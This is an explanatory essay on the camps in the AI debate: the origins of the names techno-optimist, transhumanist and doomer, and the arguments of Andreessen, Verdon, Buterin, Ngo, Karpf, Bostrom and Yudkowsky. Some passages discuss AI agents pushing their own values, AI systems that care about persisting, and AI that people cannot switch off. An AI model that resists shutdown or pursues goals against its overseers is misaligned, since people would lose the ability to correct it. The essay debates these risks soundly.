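# Techno-optimists, transhumanists and doomers: the camps in the AI debate and the people who fit none of them

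## What are the camps, and where do their names come from?

People who argue in public about artificial intelligence (AI) often sort one another into three camps: techno-optimists, transhumanists and doomers. All three words are older than the current AI debate. Some people chose their name, while others got theirs from opponents and say it misstates what they think.

Writers have placed the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom in or near all three camps. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), an early book on how very capable AI could end in catastrophe. The New Yorker profiled him in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), also titled "The Philosopher of Doomsday". In the 2026 interview *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, the journalist Steven Levy wrote that Bostrom's dark musings on AI had made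 him "a doomer godfather". James Hughes (2026), reissuing an old radio interview in *World Transhumanism (2000-09-22)*, introduced him as a founder of the World Transhumanist Association. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) presented his paper on how soon to build superintelligence as a case for "cautious acceleration", which puts him closer to the optimists. The forum post *Bostrom Goes Unheard* describes him first as somebody's "Antichrist" and then as the object of "much 'one of us' talk". When Levy asked what had changed since the 2014 book, Bostrom said, "I call myself a fretful optimist."

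Dates explain some of this spread, since Levy's phrase refers to the 2014 book and Mindplex was writing about a paper published twelve years later. But Bostrom was already both a transhumanist and a worrier in 2003. Only a few years after helping to found the transhumanists' association, he argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) that designers must give a superintelligence human-friendly motives, because it might become too powerful to stop.

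Techno-optimism is the view that technology does far more good than harm, or would with the right choices. Techno-optimists who think the good comes more or less by itself have little reason to hold AI developers back, while those who think it takes work may want a fair amount of regulation. People who want AI development to go faster are called accelerationists, and the best-known group of them calls itself "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism.

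Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology on their own bodies and minds to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. This view includes no forecast about AI, although a transhumanist may well hope that AI will speed up the medical research needed.

"Doomer" is a name, usually given by opponents, for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy or permanently disempower humanity. It can refer to someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain or to someone who puts the chance at one in ten.

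The three camps leave out a fourth group, critics who think companies and commentators oversell AI's power. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini, calls them "skeptics" and contrasts them with both optimists and pessimists, who expect AI to transform society. The website Doom or Bloom arranges public figures on a scale from doom to bloom, but still includes two members of this fourth group, the linguist Emily Bender and the writer Ed Zitron.

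### Terms that all the camps use

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Fisher and Severini say they have no "overly precise definition" of the term in mind and that people still debate the best wording. Because the definition is loose, two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion. Bostrom defined it in 2003 as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" at nearly everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, because it was clever in only one domain. He also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no single person can, but they are not integrated enough to count as one intellect, and in many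 fields a group does worse than an individual. The definition does not specify what a superintelligence is made of, so it could run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. In the abstract of his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote about the "original motivations" that designers would have to specify, without using the word "alignment". His website now describes the paper as dealing with what people have since come to call the alignment problem. In his best-known illustration, which Levy retells, an AI told to make paper clips wipes out humanity because people and their needs are in the way. This happens without anyone wanting people dead, because the designers gave the AI a goal that left out nearly everything they cared about.

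An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second part covers futures where people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. The phrase reached heads of government in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a short statement on the danger of extinction from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, then the most cited researcher in computer science, signed it. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that scientists had declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war. Fisher and Severini object that Guterres presented this as the uniform judgement of experts, when experts disagreed about the danger and about whether AGI would transform society at all.

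P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(x) means the probability of x. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and AI risk. It remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and Hinton and other senior researchers began to warn the public.

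The figures are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and depend on different conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, gives a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving gives 50 percent if someone builds superintelligence. In 2023 Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave about 50 percent for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20 percent for extinction. Irving and Christiano may therefore disagree even though both gave figures of about 50 percent.

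### Transhumanist

Most accounts credit the word "transhumanism" to Julian Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, but the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall used it in 1940. Huxley may have picked it up from him while looking for an alternative to his own phrase "evolutionary humanism". *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), a French study of the word's origins, traces Huxley's first attested use to a 1951 lecture and rejects the date of 1927 that several academic articles repeat. In a 1951 article quoted in the online reference work Critical Posthumanism, Huxley defined transhumanism as the idea that humanity tries to get past its limits and "arrive at fuller fruition".

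Later transhumanists cite Huxley's 1957 essay *Transhumanism*. "We need a name for this new belief," he wrote, and he suggested "transhumanism", which he defined as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". His programme would surprise many people who use the word today. The essay does not mention thinking machines. Huxley wanted better education, towns that were not ugly, techniques for spiritual development and a concerted policy to slow population growth. He thought most people lived far below their capacity, and he looked to the scientific study of human nature to show what they could become. He hoped the species would transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity".

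The emphasis on individual freedom came later. *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, a web page on the history of the term, traces the modern sense to the philosopher Max More and his colleagues at the Extropy Institute. More helped start the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and set out transhumanism as a philosophy in a 1990 essay. He and his circle, the Extropians, hoped for much longer lives and much greater intelligence, and distrusted anyone who would stand in the way of either. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, and that year an international group drew up the Transhumanist Declaration. They claimed that people have a moral right to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities if they wish. They also wrote that it would be tragic if needless prohibitions blocked the benefits, or if advanced technology led to the extinction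 of intelligent life. The Declaration therefore contains both the hope and the fear that a reader might expect to find in separate camps.

The Oxford English Dictionary added the word ten years later. IEET's *OED adds “transhumanism”* (2008) reported that the dictionary defined it as a belief that humanity "can evolve beyond its current limitations", especially through science and technology. The association is now called Humanity+, and its *Report on the Meaning of Transhuman* describes it as the largest transhumanist organisation in the world. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology notes that transhumanists claim humanism and the Enlightenment as their heritage, and some outside analysts partly agree, calling the movement "humanism on steroids".

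### Doomer

According to Merriam-Webster, *doomer* once meant a judge, at a time when "doom" meant a law or a judgment. The dictionary also lists the sense of someone who foretells bad outcomes, which the playwright Robert Greene used in the late sixteenth century.

Barry Popik, who collects dated early uses of American words, found few uses of "doomer" before 2005, when members of an internet forum on "peak oil" took it up. Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to fall. On 23 February 2005 one member sorted the forum's leading posters by what they thought would follow. Optimists expected no effects, moderates expected serious effects that people would survive, and doomers expected the end of the human race.

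Some members called themselves doomers, and others disputed the label at once. In March 2005 one poster told a self-described doomer that he was "a fighter, not a doomer", because nobody who thought all effort futile would write a book and hundreds of posts. In August someone else started a thread called "Being a happy doomer". Two years later the energy writer Richard Heinberg was using the word for one wing of the peak-oil movement and "techno-fixers" for the other, who expected conservation and new energy sources to see the world through.

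Outside the forums the tone was less friendly. Bull (2009), in *Meet The Doomers*, passed on a Toronto Star report about the "high priests of the doomer set", who expected the end of cheap oil to look like the film *Mad Max*. The same year the environmental writer David Holmgren, in a passage that Wiktionary's entry for *doomer* quotes, described people who went on predicting famine and war despite being "labeled Malthusian or just 'doomer'". (Thomas Malthus was the English economist who warned that population would outrun food.)

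The word "doomer" then became a joke about despair. Know Your Meme's *Doomer* (2018) dates the cartoon to 16 September 2018, when an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a drawing of a depressed 23-year-old with "no hope of career advancement". Unlike the earlier doomers, he had no theory about oil and had simply given up. The drawing belonged to a family of caricatures that began with the "30 Year-Old Boomer". Within a year or two, people were also arguing about "climate doomers", and some of those given the name accepted it.

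The use of "doomer" for people worried about AI seems to have spread in 2022 and 2023, while p(doom) was becoming more widely known. By November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days, journalists were splitting the industry into "doomers" and "boomers". Merriam-Webster illustrates the AI use with a January 2025 article from the technology site Ars Technica about a California bill to regulate AI. According to the article, critics labeled the bill's prominent backers "AI doomers".

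The example fits awkwardly with the definition above it. Merriam-Webster defines a doomer as an extreme pessimist, often one who believes that nothing can be done, but people who campaign for a law presumably think that something can. The complaint from the oil forum applies here too, because the word combines expecting the worst with giving up, and many of the people called doomers have done only one of these.

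### Techno-optimist

The optimists' name also comes from the argument over resources, a generation before the oil forums. In 1972 Donella Meadows and colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*, a report to the Club of Rome that used a computer model to argue that growth in population and industry would end in collapse unless people restrained it. They expected readers to reply that inventions would solve the problem. They called this reply "technological optimism", which they meant as a criticism, and described it as the most dangerous reaction to their findings.

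For a long time, the two sides in this debate mostly named each other. The economist Julian Simon scoffed at "the long-running running out of oil drama", and a commentator on Resilience, a site about energy and the environment, used the phrase against "global doomsters" when the price of crude reached $50 a barrel. People who sympathised with the doomsters called their opponents "cornucopian", after the horn of plenty, or used Heinberg's milder term, "techno-fixer".

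In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, a prominent investor in AI companies, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a long statement in praise of technology and growth. Others had accepted the description before him, but he wrote as "we". After the manifesto, a reader could reasonably take "techno-optimist" as the name of a group with a text that members might endorse, though nobody had written an equivalent for "doomer".

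### Chosen names and imposed ones

Whether a name is chosen or imposed depends on who is using it, and about whom. "Transhumanist" comes closest to a chosen name and "doomer" to an imposed one, but the forum's happy doomer chose his label, and a critic can apply "transhumanist" to someone who has never used it.

TESCREAL is a newer name and a clear example of an imposed one. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym, in 2023 according to *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an opinion piece in a student newspaper. It stands for seven ideologies, the first being transhumanism, that they see as one bundle behind the pursuit of AGI. In doing so, Gebru and Torres grouped together several names that people had chosen for themselves. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) wrote that "TESCREAL folks" had apparently coordinated to publicise a researcher's resignation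 from Anthropic. The phrase reflected Torres's theory of what those people have in common. Some of them might call themselves effective altruists, people who try to do the most good by evidence and calculation, and reject the theory altogether.

The name people choose for themselves is some evidence of what they believe, or at least of what they want others to think they believe. When others impose the name, it is evidence of what those others believe about them, though it may still be accurate. The critics of the California bill could have been right that its backers feared uncontrolled machine intelligence, but a reader would have to look to the backers themselves to find out.

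## What do techno-optimists argue about AI?

Techno-optimists agree that AI could do enormous good, but they disagree about whether that good is assured, what people would have to do to get it, and even whether humans have to be the ones who benefit. An investor who wants regulators out of the way and a programmer who wants vaccines developed before riskier inventions can both call themselves techno-optimists.

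### The argument in four premises

In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He argues that defending this stance requires four premises. The facts premise describes how the world is or will be, and the values premise lists the criteria for judging it. The evaluation premise is that good does or will prevail by those criteria, and the technology premise is that this is due in large part to technology.

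Danaher's model case is Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Pinker cites trends over the past 250 to 300 years as his facts and appeals to many values, from life expectancy to equal rights. Danaher calls this tactic "pluralistic overwhelm", because a critic who thinks money is overrated still has to account for the fall in child deaths. The long list makes the values premise harder to reject, but it gives less support to a forecast, since Pinker could be right about every trend and all of them could still be about to end.

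The philosopher Peter Königs rejects Danaher's definition. He defines a techno-optimist as someone who thinks technology makes the world better, whether or not the resulting world is good. Someone who thinks factory farming makes the present world bad on balance, and expects AI to reduce that evil without ending it, would be an optimist under Königs's definition but not under Danaher's. Most people arguing about AI seem to use the term as Königs does, since few of them ask whether the world is good before asking what AI will do to it.

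Optimists also differ in how much they claim. In Danaher's scheme, the strongest version is that good will certainly prevail by a wide margin and that technology is enough to bring this about. The weakest is that good may narrowly prevail and that technology is an important part of the reason. For AI policy, the most important difference is between saying that good will prevail and saying only that it can, because an optimist who says only that it can still has to work out what a good outcome would take.

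Danaher thinks nobody can defend the strong version of techno-optimism, because nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead. He cites Michael Keary, who found that climate modellers often assume smooth technical progress, although past progress came in bursts and partly through luck. The difficulty of prediction also counts against confident pessimists. Danaher defends only the claim that people can together choose good goals and build the institutions to reach them. He adds that believing this makes them more likely to try. His evidence for this second claim comes from psychology, including studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed they could affect what happened to them. This is thin support for a claim about humanity, because patients can act on their hope by taking their medicine, while nobody has that kind of control over how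 the whole world uses AI.

### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) names three sources of economic growth: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, technology is "the only perpetual source of growth". He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth". Together, these claims are a very strong form of the technology premise.

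Andreessen argues that markets then spread the gains. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of the value it produces, with the rest going to everyone else. In his account, prices fall, people spend the savings on other things, and entrepreneurs invent more things for them to buy. Andreessen calls this process the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and says it "spirals continuously upward".

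AI would speed up the spiral. Andreessen calls it a "universal problem solver" and expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI would have saved is "a form of murder".

If AI can save lives, it is hard to deny that delaying it will let some people die. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who rejects the conclusion of Andreessen's manifesto, points out that the malaria vaccine RTS,S spent 23 years in clinical trials. He blames six of those years on World Health Organization precautions that came after other regulators had approved it. But Andreessen counts only the deaths caused by delay. A government deciding whether to slow AI would also need to know how many people a faster rollout might kill. Bostrom has tried to compare the two in his work on delay, but Andreessen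 gives no estimate. He lists "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", among the names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign". He answers the worry that people could lose control of AI by stating his belief that we will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

The phrase "universal problem solver" has held up better than the rest, though in 2023 a reader could reasonably have taken it for an investor's sales talk. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and people could check the answers. This strengthens the case for very large benefits, at least in research. It is weaker evidence about when patients will benefit, because a new medicine, unlike a proof, needs a clinical trial, a factory and a licence.

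Invention also doesn't guarantee good outcomes. Danaher argues that every society needs some way of selecting among new ideas, and that the usual ways select for something other than goodness as such, such as profit in markets and popularity in democracies. Pinker and other optimists think that what sells and what helps people have overlapped well enough in the past. Andreessen's argument depends on this being true of AI too, and this is where his evaluation premise is most open to challenge.

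The manifesto contains both the "will" claim and the "can" claim. Andreessen writes that the spiral "never ends", but he also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is "open, not predetermined" and that people have a duty to fight for a better one. The two claims are consistent if Andreessen means that the spiral will continue unless people obstruct it, in which case people's main task is to remove the obstructions. His investment firm, a16z, was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast in which he and his co-founder discuss the text.

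### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a joke-filled Twitter community with a theory based on physics. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who now runs Extropic, which develops computer chips for AI. Two months later, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the theory.

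They begin with the origin of life. Following the physicist Jeremy England, they say that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy. Living things do this well, and intelligent ones do it better because they can spot patterns that lead to resources. In their account, companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that moves resources to whichever meta-organism uses them best. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which more energy is captured, and that people should help the process along.

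The word "exponentially" is based on a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. It compares the chance that a small system goes through a process with the chance that it goes through the same process in reverse. The ratio is e^(W/kT), where W is the energy the process dissipates, T is the temperature and k is a constant. A process that gives off a lot of heat is therefore very unlikely to reverse. But the theorem does not rank the possible futures of a civilisation, and extending it from molecules to stock markets requires an analogy that the theorem does not provide.

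The argument about markets borrows from Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In its simplest form, the theorem equates the rate at which average fitness rises with the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms that grow by 10 percent a year and the other half of firms that do not grow. Average growth starts at 5 percent and rises as the growing firms take a larger share, at first by a quarter of a percentage point a year. If every firm grew by 5 percent, the average would not change. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* concludes that regulation slows progress because regulators suppress variance.

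The arithmetic is correct, but "fitness" here means only how fast something multiplies, not whether it benefits anyone. The model also works only if a failed variant harms nobody else, which is roughly true of a bankrupt company but not of an engineered virus. The physicist Steve Hsu raised a similar worry with Verdon in July 2026 on his podcast, Manifold. He said that people who fear AI would accept plenty of variance if they could remove the outcomes that are bad for humanity. Verdon replied that nobody can remove only those outcomes, because breakthroughs also come from unlikely events. Much of the disagreement between accelerationists and their critics is over whether he is right.

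In the same interview, Verdon said that e/acc measures good by free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. He tracks it on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. From the standpoint of physics, he said, suffering is "not even an objective thing". In his view, pleasure and pain are rough signals about whether a creature will survive, and people who pursue pleasure for its own sake end up with slot machines and TikTok.

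Verdon differs from most optimists in what he values. By his measure, machines that captured half the sun's output would count as a triumph even if no people were left. He does not wish for that, and hopes for a "symbiotic outcome" in which AI gives people longer lives and better genes. But he expects some machines to develop entirely independently of people, and says he is "at peace with all these paths".

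A reader commenting beneath the founding notes objected that a process can be natural, and even inevitable, without being good. The reader imagined a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. Verdon's best reply is practical. He tells people to "accelerate or die", since whoever holds back will lose to someone who does not. Even if he is right about who wins, that gives people a reason to want to be on the winning side but doesn't show that its victory would be good.

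The slogan also complicates the "will" claim. Verdon calls progress inevitable, yet he describes an Earth that progresses slowly until an asteroid wipes it out, because its people never built the means to deflect it. He seems to mean that intelligence will spread somewhere, whether or not our civilisation takes part.

Much of what he wants from governments does not depend on the physics. He thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capabilities, which would let one company or country dominate the rest. He favours open-source models and privately owned computing power as protection against this. He expects that China and America would both secretly break an agreement to pause. He often uses "doomers" to mean people who would centralise control, whatever they forecast. He now accepts that some central control may be useful, but thinks that no current proposal has the right scope and that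 it is best to have no regulation "for now".

He also told his interviewers that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character". Twitter rewarded extremes, so he took the position furthest from the Bay Area's consensus on AI safety to pull opinion back towards the middle. His early posts may therefore not reflect what he believed, though he defended most of the same ideas at length in 2026.

### Defensive acceleration

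Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people can reduce the worst risks without giving up progress by choosing which technologies to speed up. He published a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism", six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, and Fortune (2023) presented it as a response. Buterin calls his position "d/acc", and Unchained quotes him as saying that the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential.

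To see what "differential" means, suppose one group of scientists is working on rapid vaccines and another on software that makes it easy to design viruses, and both will eventually succeed. The world is much safer in the meantime if the vaccines come first. Judging by the programme for Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), Buterin's allies want to speed up defences against disease, secure cryptography, sturdier physical infrastructure, and "public epistemics", which means tools that help people find out what is true.

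Buterin also has a political reason, which is that he thinks landscapes shape governments. He argues that people on islands and mountains can be open and democratic because their land is easy to defend, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. He wants inventors to make the world easier to defend, as mountains are. He objects to plans from either side of the AI debate that mean giving a few people "extreme and opaque power and hoping that they use it wisely".

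Of the three versions, d/acc makes the most modest use of the technology premise. Andreessen praises technology as a whole, while Buterin praises only some of it, developed in the right order. His claim is a "can" claim, and it depends on people being able to tell defensive technology from offensive technology, which is difficult with AI. A model that finds security holes for a company to repair will find the same holes for a thief. Buterin's appearance on the 80,000 Hours podcast included a discussion of whether AGI would favour attackers or defenders. If it favours attackers, the defences need a long head start, and d/acc begins to require some way of holding other technologies back, which is what accelerationists most dislike. Buterin's supporters can answer that vaccines and secure software are worth having whatever AI turns out to do.

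Verdon and Buterin debated each other in 2026, on a podcast that a16z posted as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describe e/acc as pushing ahead as quickly as possible and d/acc as going more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Even so, both men want AI power spread widely, and Verdon told Manifold that the remedy for harmful uses of AI is better AI protecting computers and human health, a view close to Buterin's own. But Buterin worries much more about losing control to the machines. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credited Buterin with combining ideas that people often think conflict, as Nielsen also tries to do with his own "wise optimism".

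### Were past fears wrong?

Many optimists rely on history more than on theory. Andreessen opens by listing the charges people bring against technology: it takes jobs, lowers wages, corrupts children, and is always about to ruin everything. He answers that technology has solved problems such as starvation, through the Green Revolution in farming, and darkness, through electric light. He could also have cited the collapse that peak-oil doomers were predicting in 2005, which never came.

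Technology has a good record on jobs and scarcity. Andreessen notes that in 2019, after centuries of warnings about machines, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. Anyone who predicts that a new technology will impoverish nearly everybody should have to explain why its effects would differ from those of earlier technologies.

Other fears came true. Ngo points out that people who feared what industry would do to war were right, as two world wars showed. He also argues that advances in logistics and disease control made factory farming possible, and that it kills a number of animals each year comparable to the number of humans who have ever lived. Whether factory farming belongs in the record depends on the values premise, since a historian who counts only human welfare will leave it out.

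Some warnings look false in hindsight because people acted on them. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases in fridges and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst of the damage never happened. A list of failed predictions of disaster will include cases like this, where the people who gave the warning deserve much of the credit.

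The record is also incomplete, because if a technology had killed everybody, nobody would be here to list it among the fears that came true. This does not make such an event likely, but it makes a clean record weaker evidence than it looks. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. An optimist can count the Cold War as one more catastrophe that did not happen, while Ngo attributes that outcome to luck and a few brave individuals.

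Most of Andreessen's examples also involve people living with a problem, trying things, and keeping what worked. That method works only if enough people and institutions survive each failure and can try again. They probably will when AI fails in medicine or in offices, so the historical argument supports the optimists there. It is much less relevant to an AI system that people cannot switch off.

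### Ngo's objection

Ngo accepts that techno-optimism was right for nearly all of human history. He thinks its success has made the simple version outdated, because technology is now powerful enough to cause harm on the largest scale. His examples are war, factory farming and the growing damage that a careless or malicious person can do, for instance with an engineered pathogen. But he says these problems alone would not have changed his mind, because richer countries fight fewer wars, cheap substitutes may end factory farming, and the solutions people propose could do more harm than the problems themselves.

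AI changes Ngo's mind about techno-optimism. While AI remains a tool, he expects it to magnify both the benefits and the dangers of technology, and he does not know which will grow faster. After that, he expects AI systems to act as agents with values of their own. Optimists trust free people to improve the world because people mostly push it towards what they value, but artificial agents making millions of decisions would push it towards their own values. Ngo thinks these values will most likely be good, perhaps kinder than ours, but if they are not, humanity has no "reset button".

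Ngo's alternative is "techno-humanism", a name he borrows from the historian Yuval Harari. He wants people to put as much effort into understanding values, minds and institutions as into building machines. This would mean studying what motivates AI systems and testing new ways of voting and settling disagreements. It is still an optimist's programme, since he wants scientists to do the work with help from AI.

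One commenter replied to him that techno-optimists are already humanists, and pointed to a writer on progress who celebrates cheaper sculpture and a plan to end tooth decay with bacteria. That may be true of many optimists, but it does not address the argument about agents. Verdon comes closer when he says that present AI systems are "stateless machines", which start up, do some work from a set of notes and shut down, with little or no interest in their own survival. He says people who fear them are imagining greedy humans. This is a fair reply about systems that work that way, but Verdon accepts that developers could build systems that do care about persisting, and his reply would not cover those.

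A second reply, from Ngo, is that there is plenty of time on a cosmic scale, so moving faster gains very little. Someone with a fatal illness might disagree. How much people should give up for later generations is a question about values, so Ngo and Andreessen could answer it differently even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

### Karpf's case for pragmatism

In *On technological optimism and technological pragmatism*, the media scholar David Karpf objects to committing to optimism before looking at the evidence. He found many examples in old issues of *WIRED* magazine, where the writer Stewart Brand asked in 1995 whether people behave better when they think things are getting better. Brand thought they did, because hopeful people invest in the future while people who expect decline grab what they can.

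Karpf finds the reverse just as plausible. People may take what they want without guilt if they are sure that everyone will be richer, and may save if they expect hard times. His objection also applies to Danaher, who recommends optimism partly for its effects, and even more to Verdon, who says that people who dwell on AI disaster make it more likely. Karpf adds that a generation of technology leaders has now tried optimism, with unimpressive results. In 2008, the year of the financial crash, *WIRED*'s founding editor was still calling it "a strategy for living".

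Karpf would rather ask how a technology works and what it cannot do, how existing money and power will affect its use, and who could change the likely result. He says people worried about what generative AI will do should work on suitable regulation, and people worried about inequality should raise taxes. He calls this approach "pragmatism", a term he takes from the scholar James Carey, who used it in 2005 after the dotcom crash. Carey's pragmatists expected "no guarantees" of either progress or ruin.

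Danaher answers part of this well. The optimism he defends requires people to make realistic plans and carry them out, and he explicitly rules out being passive. An optimist of his kind could ask all of Karpf's questions, and Buterin in effect asks them when he tries to decide which inventions should come first.

Verdon's experience suggests a stronger reply. He says he had to be a "slightly insane optimist" to start designing a new kind of AI chip from scratch. Karpf's questions suit the near future, where people can estimate what a technology will do. A sensible person who asked them about a very young company would often decide not to join it, yet some of those companies succeed. But when a start-up fails, its investors lose money they had agreed to risk. A failed bet on AI would also harm many people whom nobody has asked.

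## Is transhumanism a side in the argument over AI?

Transhumanists agree that longer lives, sharper minds and less suffering would be worth having, for anyone who wants them, but they disagree about what AI will bring. They include some of the most hopeful people in the AI debate and some of the most frightened.

### What transhumanists want

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) sets out the movement's hopes and fears in what are now eight points, without any judgment about which outcome is more likely. Its only mention of AI is a call for the well-being of "any future artificial intellects" to count, along with that of humans and animals. It also calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks. Someone could sign the Declaration and campaign either to speed AI up or to stop it.

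*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the fullest argument for the goal itself. Bostrom thinks humans can experience only a small part of what minds could experience. A chimpanzee cannot understand human philosophy, and people may be just as unable to imagine the life of a "posthuman", a being with far greater capacities than anyone has now. Some of those lives might be extremely good.

Bostrom argues that such a life could be valuable to us even if nobody today wants it. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that your values are exactly the things you would want to desire if you knew them perfectly and had thought about them as clearly as you could. A person who has never heard music might value it in this sense, and posthuman goods may likewise already be among our values. The argument shows only that they may be, so Bostrom's core value is the modest one that people should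 have the opportunity to explore.

He sets three conditions for the project: global security, technological progress and wide access. Security and access conflict when a technology is dangerous. About 150,000 people die every day without the chance to become posthuman, so wide access is a reason to hurry, "other things being equal". But an existential catastrophe would end the project for everybody, and he calls global security the project's "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement".

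This settles little about AI, as some rough arithmetic shows. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay, just under 1 percent of the world population of six billion given in Bostrom's essay. Assuming that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths and that only people now alive count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one percentage point. If future generations count too, a much smaller reduction would be enough. Two transhumanists who accept everything Bostrom says about values can still disagree about whether a year of safety research would lower the risk that much, or at all.

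Bostrom writes that "Transhumanism does not entail technological optimism." *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) collects the movement's main essays, and in the opening chapter More agrees that no specific predictions are essential to transhumanism. But he thinks some optimism is unavoidable. He says nobody can believe that radical improvements to human life are possible and desirable while also believing that "we are doomed to failure or disaster".

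This would rule out someone who thinks catastrophe is certain, but not someone who thinks it is likely, because an outcome can be possible and desirable but improbable. A person who gives humanity a one in ten chance of a wonderful posthuman future can still be a transhumanist.

### The same hope with opposite forecasts

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who went to work for Google, is the movement's best-known optimist. He extends past exponential trends in computing into the future, and expects AI to match people by 2029 and people to merge with it by about 2045. He imagines intelligence then spreading outward and transforming the "dumb" matter of the universe. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* groups him with the roboticist Hans Moravec as futurists who imagined a technological paradise. The trends Kurzweil relies on are evidence about when machines will become capable, but much weaker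 evidence that the merger will go well, because more computing power doesn't necessarily make a machine friendlier to people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky came out of the same movement and was active among the Extropians. In 2000 he founded an institute to bring superintelligence about sooner. He then came to believe that a superintelligence would probably not share human values unless its designers solved a very hard problem first. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to that problem. Yudkowsky now expects that building superintelligence under anything like present conditions would kill everyone, though his idea of a good future has changed far less than his forecast.

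Yudkowsky's policy views changed as well. In 2013 More wrote that even the most risk-minded transhumanists supported "strong yet cautious" technological progress and thought that trying to block it would only add to the danger. Yudkowsky now wants an international halt to advanced AI research, enforced by governments with military strikes on data centres if necessary.

Even so, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, did not want the halt to be permanent. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, wrote in June 2022 that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI "would be the worst catastrophe in history" and would lose nearly all of the future's value. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes this and his later remarks, in which he said the two worst outcomes were that humanity either rushed to superintelligence and was destroyed by it, or never built it. He thought the rush much more likely. He expected that in a realistic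 future where humanity survived, society would overreact somewhat and wait longer than it needed to.

The post's author agrees that never building such a machine would be tragic, but far less tragic than everyone dying. If the only alternative were to build it now, the author would accept a risk of extinction of more than 2 percent but far less than 50 percent.

Bensinger was describing the views of a few leaders in 2022, and MIRI's public message has since been almost entirely about stopping AI development. But his statement is hard to reconcile with the common idea that doomers dislike technology. Someone who thinks never building AGI would be a historic catastrophe, but still campaigns against building it now, must think the danger is very great.

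### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres see this shared hope as the most important fact about the AI debate. Torres made the argument in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), and the two published an academic version in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They start by asking why companies are trying to build AGI.

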